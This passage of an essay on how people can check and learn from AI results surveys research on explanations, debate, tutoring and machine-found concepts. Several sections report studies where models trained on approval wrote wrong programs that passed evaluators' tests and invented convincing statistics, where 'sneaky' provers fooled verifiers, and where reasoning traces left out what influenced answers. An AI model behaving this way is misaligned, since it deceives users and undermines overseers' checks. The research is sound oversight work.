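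An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree will raise a and lower e. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time and each share moves by ten points, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, although people have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would be as accurate as the system, so a more telling test is whether people with explanations are more accurate than the system alone.

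Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best combined team. Explanations that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would produce that pattern. They then ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

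Language models write far more fluent explanations than the systems of 2020 did, but these can mislead too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged eight AI answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The 25 people who saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering, accepted 64.5 per cent of the answers, and 54 of the 129 they accepted (41.9 per cent) were wrong. Another 25 people saw only a summary of the reasoning. They accepted 58.5 per cent, of which 43.6 per cent were wrong. The groups are too small to show whether traces are better than summaries, and the error rates depend on how many wrong answers the experimenters included. But participants accepted more answers when they had traces or explanations to read, even though accepting a wrong answer meant missing a bonus.

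An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, came out differently. The model was right on 60 per cent of the questions. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only its answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones and recovered from 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was

0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%

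With explanations written by a language model, accuracy rose to 72.5 per cent. The model's own accuracy was 60 per cent, so people could not have reached this score just by agreeing with it more often. They must have rejected a good number of its errors. Part of the reason may be that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. This cannot be the whole reason, because explanations by human experts raised accuracy on the same questions only to 55.5 per cent.

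### Training on approval

Whether an explanation helps or misleads also depends on what the model's training rewarded. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict such ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

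One small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. For the questions, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run tests of their own. Nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the training. Wen and colleagues then counted how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs:

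| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model could write wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely even more on tests. When answering questions, the trained model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence.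 One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of economic statistics the model had made up.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on average on the programs written after training, so they were not being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause.

These were small models from 2023, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The result shows what training on hurried approval can do, but it doesn't measure how often current systems mislead careful experts. Later results are mixed. In the false-trust experiment, people in 2026 still accepted many wrong answers that came with reasoning, but the experiment did not compare a model before and after training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)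 tries to repair the reward itself by having a weaker judge read a critic's argument about an answer before scoring it, which helped.

Rewarding only correct answers creates a different problem, because it can make a model's solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

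### Training for solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues therefore tried to reward solutions for being both correct and checkable. They trained a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller one, the *verifier*, which scores how convincing a solution is. They wanted the pair to have two properties. Write h for a helpful prover, s for any prover of the same kind, and v for the verifier's verdict, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject":

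completeness: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every problem x and every s, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

The checking program in the definition of NP has both properties exactly, but a trained verifier can only approximate them because it is a language model and may accept a clever wrong solution.

In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned the most reward for correct, convincing solutions, and a sneaky one for incorrect, convincing solutions. In the next round, the verifier learned from the sneaky solutions that had fooled the previous verifier.

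Over the training rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although they had played no part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. They suggest that one way to avoid this loss is to let the model reason freely and then write a separate argument for people to check, as mathematicians do when they write up a proof.

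The method has failed under some conditions. Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The sneaky solutions also got subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though the researchers warn that this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A more basic limit is that rewarding the provers requires knowing the right answers. This is easy for school mathematics, but training on questions that no expert can answer would need some other source of truth.

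*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human checker who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a round of questioning would pass a false claim even if carried out correctly, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If these rates are at most 20 and 10 per cent, a false claim passes one round at most 30 per cent of the time. If errors are independent between rounds, the chance that it passes five is at most 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of one per cent. Extra rounds hardly help if the person misunderstands the subject and makes the same mistake every time.

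### Debate before a less expert judge

A reader can also have a second machine challenge the first. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The idea is that an equally capable opponent will find the weak step in a false argument, so the judge only has to assess that step. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

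Of the two, consultancy is closer to reading a machine's explanation of its own result, and it works badly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that Akbir Khan and colleagues found judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate as the consultants became more capable. When Julian Michael and colleagues used human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because consultants withheld the relevant evidence. These experiments may exaggerate the danger, since an ordinary assistant isn't told to defend wrong answers. But someone reading an explanation from a model that is confidently wrong is in the same position as those judges.

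Debate has usually done better than consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after a debate but fell by 1.3 per cent after a consultancy. The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reports a larger gain for human judges after debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. However, the judges were ten points less accurate before the debates than before the consultancies, so they had more room to improve. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, has a p-value of 1.0 and gives no real support for that claim.

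Results for AI judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, language models role-playing particular people judged more accurately than those people did, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1. Neither machine nor human judges are reliably better, so a user would have to test a machine judge on her own kind of question.

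Kirchner and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which debates between humans did not help judges who had little time. They also point out that most of the studies favouring debate used questions about a story, where debaters support their claims with verified quotations. These debaters have information the judge lacks, and they can share it by quoting the story. A machine whose only advantage is better reasoning can't do this, and its opponent's objection may be as hard to follow as the original argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2025 tests of several oversight methods in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

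### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Besides checking whether an argument holds up, researchers can test whether it is faithful. To do this, they need to know something about what produced the answer, so they usually plant a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The experimenters then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option, which they have picked at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and they can check whether the hint appears in its reasoning trace, or *chain of thought*.

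Models often leave such hints out, but how often depends heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Anyone judging it by the harmful hints alone would have badly overestimated how much it reported. In other experiments in the same review, models trained to reason at length were considerably more faithful than those without such training, though with only one type of hint.

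*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that counting mentions can mislead in both directions. A model may mention the professor only in a final comparison, after reaching the answer in some other way. It may also leave the professor out and still report its reasoning accurately. Suppose a student hears that the professor favours B, looks harder for arguments for B, finds a good one and writes it down. The argument led her to B, and it may be right, but her essay does not explain why she never looked for arguments for C.

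*Thought Branches* (2025) investigates where a hint affects a model's chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain at a given sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and see how the distribution of final answers changes. A hint might cause one obviously illogical step, or it might slightly bias many sentences. A reader might notice the illogical step, but each of the biased sentences might look reasonable.

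*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns the idea into a general test. In faithful reasoning, the question should affect the answer by way of the written text:

question → written reasoning → answer

When a program's written reasoning is unfaithful, the program also takes a shortcut from the question straight to the answer. One test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a program that checks whether a number is a multiple of 9 writes "the digits add up to 18" and answers yes. If we change the 18 to 19 and it still answers yes, it did not use the sum, and something else, such as the last digit, produced the answer.

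These tests need access that ordinary readers rarely have, and the findings may not carry over to new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Ordinary readers can at least avoid giving the model hints by asking again in a new conversation without revealing which answer they expect.

### What a reader can do

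Suppose the program that warned about the kitchen socket now attributes the problem to a loose joint behind the socket that heats up whenever the kettle runs. The owner is not an electrician, but she can do four things before she relies on this explanation.

Before asking the program about other sockets with an equally loose joint, she puts the explanation away and writes down what it implies about them. One that serves a tumble dryer should be dangerous, and one that serves a bedside lamp should not. If the program warns about the lamp too, either she has misunderstood the explanation or the program's warnings are based on something other than the explanation. If it agrees with her, an electrician's measurement can still prove them both wrong. Making these predictions tests the abilities that Hills and Ylikoski associate with understanding, and Rozenblit and Keil's results show why feeling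 that she understands is a poor substitute for the test. But those experiments did not test whether making predictions protects people from a machine's errors, so that claim rests on argument.

**One way to test an explanation is to ask which step would fail if the claim were false.** If a program warns that a joint is unsound, a reader can ask which of its readings would be different if the joint were sound. If the program can't name any, the readings don't support the warning. With a proof, the reader can try the same steps on a case where the conclusion is known to be false. The windmill argument passes this test because it breaks down for 21, where a second cross appears. An argument that also worked for 21 would prove something false. For similar reasons, Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists look for ways to refute their explanations. The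 test is logically sound, but the machine's answer is another argument that needs checking, since a capable machine may name a step that sounds crucial and is not.

She can compare the explanation with one for the opposite answer by asking, in a new conversation, for the best case that the socket is safe. If she finds it just as convincing, the first explanation should not have persuaded her. This step has the most experimental support, since judges who heard the two sides debate usually did better than those who heard only one side. Two separate essays may help less because neither responds to the other, so she should show each essay to the conversation that produced the other and ask for a reply.

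**It may help to use a critic with no stake in the answer.** An electrician who charges the same whatever he finds is better placed to judge whether a house needs new sockets than one who sells them. A machine critic would have no stake if its training did not reward it for pleasing the user or agreeing with the first machine. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed the harm that rewarding approval can do, but not that a neutral critic finds more errors. Critics in debates still help, even though each has to defend one side. A critic built on the same model as the first machine may also share its blind spots, as the overlapping AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study did.

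The owner can carry out all four steps because she can follow a sentence about a loose joint and a kettle. If she could not follow the explanation, the reply to her question or the critic's objection, she would again have to judge the program by its track record.

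## Recovering understanding from a machine's result

Someone who cannot follow a machine's explanation now may learn enough to follow it later. Chess and Go are good places to look for such learning because programs have been far stronger than people at both games for years. Tournament players must also choose their moves without help, so their moves show what they have learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

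AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. Even so, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, hoping that people could learn them.

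For each position, the network calculates a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took two lines of play, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rejected, and looked for a list of weights v such that, along the two lines,

v · z(preferred line) > v · z(rejected line)

The dot means multiplying each number in z by its weight in v and adding the results. They wanted most of the weights to be zero so that v would pick out something specific. Each v was a candidate concept that they could study without having a name for it.

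Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept was prominent, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They dropped 97.6 per cent of the candidates because this teaching failed. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because those concepts were not new enough compared with the patterns in human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both tests.

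Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to further puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted how often a player chose AlphaZero's move:

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

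All four players improved, but these percentages are based on few puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and the percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved one more puzzle than before, and the group went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. If the puzzles were independent, luck alone would produce a difference that large only a few times in a hundred, but several of them tested the same concept.

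The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters who had practised on the same kind of puzzle without seeing AlphaZero's solutions might have improved too, for instance by realising that the obvious move was usually wrong. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The results support that possibility, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

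If the concepts were responsible, the players gained one of the abilities on Alison Hills's list, since they could apply what they had seen to a similar case. The scores do not show whether they could also explain why AlphaZero's move was good. They learned from examples, as an apprentice might learn to find loose joints by watching an electrician who never explains her work.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

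In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Within about a year, other programs were stronger than any human player, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

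They judged each move with KataGo, another superhuman program, using

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 52 per cent, the player's move gets a quality score of 97. These scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues compared players with themselves over time, so the rise did not come simply from stronger players replacing weaker ones.

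Players also became more original. In every game, there is a first move that makes the sequence so far different from all earlier games in the records. After 2016 this move came earlier, although it should tend to come later as the records grow. These new moves also became less risky. Allowing for the player and the stage of the game, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves before the programs arrived, but only about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

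Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising the programs' moves could explain much of this. They set aside the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which would have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the pre-2016 records, so that copying those sequences would no longer count as original, and the rise in originality hardly changed.

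This is good evidence against pure memorisation, but players could still be imitating programs in other ways. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could match its second choice, or the first choice of another program. Players might also have picked up general habits, such as invading a corner early, without knowing why they work. They could then play well in a new position and still be unable to say when the habit would fail.

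The study cannot establish the cause with certainty either, because the programs became available to all professionals at about the same time. Still, a sudden improvement after 66 flat years is hard to attribute to anything other than the programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether originality made the play better. The result goes further than the chess experiment in showing that professionals did better in real games, over several years, in positions that no program had prepared them for.

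### Looking for the principle behind a machine's design

Scientists sometimes start with a machine's finished design and work backwards to understand why it works. Gravitational-wave detectors send laser light down long arms and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published detector designs found by a search program, many of which performed better in simulations than the best human designs. One of the program's additions was a ring, about three kilometres long, that the light travelled around before it was measured. This made little sense to the physicists at first, but after months of work they concluded that it was probably a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier and nobody had tried in practice.

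Knowing the principle lets physicists look for a simpler layout that uses it, or judge whether it would still work with imperfect mirrors. They don't yet have a working detector of this kind, so they have explained only a simulated result. They have not yet explained many of the other designs in the collection.

The physicists recognised the principle because it was already in the literature, just as mathematicians could quickly understand the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture because many of its ideas were familiar. These successes give some reason to expect that people can understand machine results that combine known ideas in overlooked ways, but they are weaker evidence about results that depend on an idea nobody has had.

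The work of understanding the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 has hardly begun. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, call such results verified but not understood until mathematicians can explain them, criticise them and extend their methods. So far, only the results with checked formal proofs count as verified. Days after the release, nobody could tell which results would eventually be explained, as the detector ring was, and which would stay unexplained.

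### What ready answers do to learning

In refusing the truth, Lessing assumed that people stop looking once they have it. Experiments test something close to this assumption by comparing students who can get answers from a machine with students who cannot.

In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor, or without AI. During practice, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI, and those who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI.

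*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that the tutor largely removed the harm by giving hints instead of answers. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this as a benefit. The tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but they did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised alone.

Scores on work done with AI are therefore poor evidence of learning. This limits what we can conclude from *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025), which studied an AI system that reviewed university students' mathematical proofs. In an experiment with 148 students, those with the system did better on homework than those without it. Students who used the system more often also scored higher on the final exam, but they chose how often to use it, and more motivated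 students may have used it more.

Other studies point to harm outside the school Bastani studied. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. These records have the advantage over a short experiment of covering ordinary study, but they make it harder to isolate the cause. Four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, which competes with chatbots for students' time.

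A more recent experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. Students with AI also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information.

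The tasks may explain part of the difference from Bastani's result. A pupil who copies the solution to an equation skips practising what the exam tests, whereas a student who lets AI help with the wording of an essay can spend the time she saves on the subject. If students chose how to use AI, the comparison between the two ways of using it is less secure than the main result, because those who asked questions may already have been more interested in the topic.

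Tests of systems built for teaching have mostly gone well:

- In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils aged about 14 to 16 revised science with an AI tutor or in their usual way. The tutor group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the others 11.39, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But almost a third of the 929 pupils dropped out, and more of them left the comparison group. If those who left were mostly weak pupils, the trial understates the benefit; if they were mostly strong ones, it overstates it.
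- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors, where "equivalent" means that they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.
- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools, in which human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. They approved the vast majority without changes. The trial did not measure whether what pupils learned would last for months.

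The experiments do not show that a machine should always withhold the answer, because the tutors also differed from ordinary chatbots in other ways, such as using hints that teachers had helped to write. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a better-controlled experiment, in which one group gets a tutor that withholds the answer, another gets a tutor that can explain it, and a third gets no tutor. Everyone would take a test without AI two weeks later. The researchers have not yet run the experiment.

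Lessing was partly right. Some people do learn less when they can have the answer, but others learn more. The professional Go players improved even though a program could give them the best move in almost any position. They had a strong reason to learn from the programs because they would have to play their next opponent without one, while a pupil who wants to finish her homework has much less reason to learn from a program.

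These students were learning things that somebody already understood, so a teacher could write good hints and judge the explanations. Nobody can do this yet for a result that only a machine has found. Before reading the machine's proof, a mathematician could still ask it for a series of hints, like the one Timothy Gowers proposed as a measure of difficulty, and try to finish the argument herself. That would at least show her which steps she could have found and which contain something new.

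### Whether people need to keep up

Some scientists think that people should stop expecting to understand what machines find. In his comment *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argues that our attempts to do so will become steadily less successful, and that we need not regret this. He thinks our way of understanding is only one among many, and that we can admire a machine for going beyond it as we admire an athlete.

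Schwartz's example from physics is the search for top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from the debris they leave. Physicists traditionally looked for features they could interpret, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated collisions do better. Researchers can extract some readable features from the networks, but Schwartz says the full network always outperforms those features, and its value lies in what those features miss. He also suggests that physicists prize symmetries partly because they make physics simpler for human minds, and that a machine may use more powerful concepts that people could never grasp.

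The extra accuracy could come from thousands of small effects rather than from such a concept. Each effect would be easy to understand, but no one could keep them all in mind at once. A physicist could then understand most of what the network relies on and trust its track record for the rest.

Schwartz supports his forecast by comparing the number of connections in brains and networks. He gives a human brain about 100 trillion synapses and a cat's about 10 trillion, while PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, had 540 billion parameters. The largest models were growing about tenfold a year, so he expected them to pass us by the end of the decade. Explaining science to people would then, he thought, be like teaching calculus to a cat. But by his own figures a cat has nearly twenty times as many connections as PaLM, and a version of PaLM could answer university science questions and show its working,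 which no cat can do. The number of connections is therefore a poor guide to who can explain what to whom. People also have language and notation, which let them build difficult ideas out of simpler ones over many years.

Krenn and colleagues took a different view in the same issue of the journal. According to Schwartz, they argued that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. Schwartz compares this to the saying that you do not understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child, and replies that a child has the same kind of brain as a Nobel laureate, whereas a machine may not.

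He has a point about what it takes for a machine to understand. The electrician next door understands the fire even if she can't explain it to the boy, who may lack the background. A machine may likewise fail to teach us because of our own limitations. Yet Krenn's criterion is a sensible test of what people have gained. If physicists can use an idea in a new experiment after a machine has explained it, they have understood something, and if none of them can, they are still relying on the machine.

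In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), computational biologist Matthew Carter agrees with Schwartz that machines may come to work with concepts unlike ours, but thinks people should prepare for this. He worries that useful discoveries will be lost in machine output that nobody can interpret. He calls for public repositories of AI findings, AI systems built to explain results instead of finding new ones, and a "translation layer" between human and machine science. He also wants researchers to study how communities of AI scientists develop, so that people notice when the AIs' concepts begin to diverge from ours.

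Carter overstates the need for interpretation when he writes that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. His own example, metformin, shows that they can. His proposal makes more sense as a way to decide which unexplained results deserve attention. Users of the translation layer would also have to check that it had explained the original finding, not a simpler one that resembles it.

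One objection to all such efforts is that scientists have always lost some understanding and managed without it. Few physicists can derive every result their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists stopped doing something themselves in the past, other people, such as instrument makers, specialists and teachers, usually understood it. A physicist who doubted a detector could ask the person who built it, but when AI takes over a task, there may be nobody to ask. They add that earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can also take over the checks that people would use to discover its mistakes.

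This reply is convincing about skills, but it applies less well to new results. If a machine proves a theorem that nobody understands, mathematicians know one more thing than before and have lost nothing, but they do lose something if they stop learning to prove theorems because the machine does it for them. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which programmers learned to use a new software library. Those with AI help understood the library less well afterwards, were worse at finding faults, and did not save a significant amount of time. If a whole profession learned this way, it would eventually have no one who could investigate a doubtful result.

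They propose four rules. A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. Anyone who relies on an unexplained result in an argument should disclose that, so readers do not mistake it for an understood one. Funders and institutions should pay for and reward the work of explaining such results. That work should begin with findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse.

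These rules would let people use a treatment before anyone can explain it, and they would not require nine mathematicians for every manuscript. But they depend on researchers knowing what they understand, and the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth give reason to doubt that they do. To address this, Heidari and Mohseni propose testing understanding in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where people have to answer questions without AI. They admit that companies that develop AI may ignore the rules, and that explaining a result that already works uses money that could go toward finding another.

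### Concepts that people may lack

Heidari and Mohseni assume that people could understand many machine results if they made the effort. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models also use distinctions that no human concept matches. They call these *xeno-representations*, from the Greek word for "foreign". If M is the set of distinctions a model uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately put into their own concepts, the xeno-representations are whatever remains:

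X = M \ H

To show that X might not be empty, they count the possible distinctions. If a network can be in N different internal states, each group of those states is a possible distinction, so there are 2ᴺ of them. With only 300 states, this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An idealised network with infinitely many states has more possible distinctions than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no finite description.

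But the counting argument shows only that foreign concepts are possible, not that the network uses them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an open empirical question. The same argument shows that there are more sets of whole numbers than descriptions of them, yet nobody concludes that ordinary arithmetic rests on ideas we cannot grasp.

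To find actual ones, Pierucci and colleagues would look for an internal pattern with three properties. It should recur reliably in a range of contexts. Changing it should change what the model does:

P(behaviour | do(pattern = z + δ)) ≠ P(behaviour | do(pattern = z))

Here z is the pattern's normal value and δ is the change the researchers make. An equally large change in a random direction should not have the same effect. If it does, the researchers may only have disrupted the model. Lastly, attempts to interpret the pattern should keep failing or producing conflicting answers while the pattern stays stable.

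They imagine a pattern in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a law applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "a broken expectation", but the phrase could be only an approximation of a more exact distinction the model is using. The example shows how a person could begin to learn a foreign concept by starting from the nearest familiar one and studying where it doesn't fit.

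The last of the three properties is the hardest to interpret, because people may later come to understand a pattern that fits no existing concept. The concept of an electron dropping between numbered orbits explains Balmer's formula. Nobody had that concept in 1885, but Bohr had it by 1913. Similarly, AlphaZero's new chess concepts had no human names, but grandmasters apparently learned to use some of them.

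Existing evidence doesn't settle how common such patterns are. Researchers found many human concepts in AlphaZero, but mostly by starting from concepts that people already had. Pierucci and colleagues point out that this method will find familiar ideas whether or not there are also unfamiliar ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a chess network's concepts became less human-like as it became more capable. The researchers also tested whether human concepts could still be detected in the network when it was given positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Accuracy at detecting knight outposts (knights on well-protected advanced squares) fell from 84 to 72 per cent, and training the detection method on Chess960 alone did not improve it. The network's version of the concept seems partly tied to familiar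 positions, but this could mean that it understands outposts less well than a good player does, rather than that it has a deeper idea that players lack.

Schut and colleagues removed concepts that they could not teach to a weaker program, so the grandmaster study cannot show how much lies beyond human reach. The discarded concepts may have been too difficult, or they may have been coincidences in a few positions, with nothing to learn from them. Suppose that, in a similar experiment, a weaker program quickly learned a concept from examples and played better, but strong players did not improve after studying the same examples for years with the best explanations anyone could produce. That would be a good reason to think that people lack something the program has, though not proof, since a better teacher might succeed.

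People may also fail to understand a result because no simple explanation of it exists. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by calculating backwards from all possible endings. In some of these positions, a player can force a win only by finding the right moves for more than 500 turns. Grandmasters can make little sense of many of these moves, and perhaps the only reason a given move wins is that every reply eventually loses. If a small program could play such positions perfectly without looking up the answers, it would have to contain some compact rule, which people could try to extract. But if perfect play requires the complete table of answers, even a stronger mind would have no better explanation to give us.
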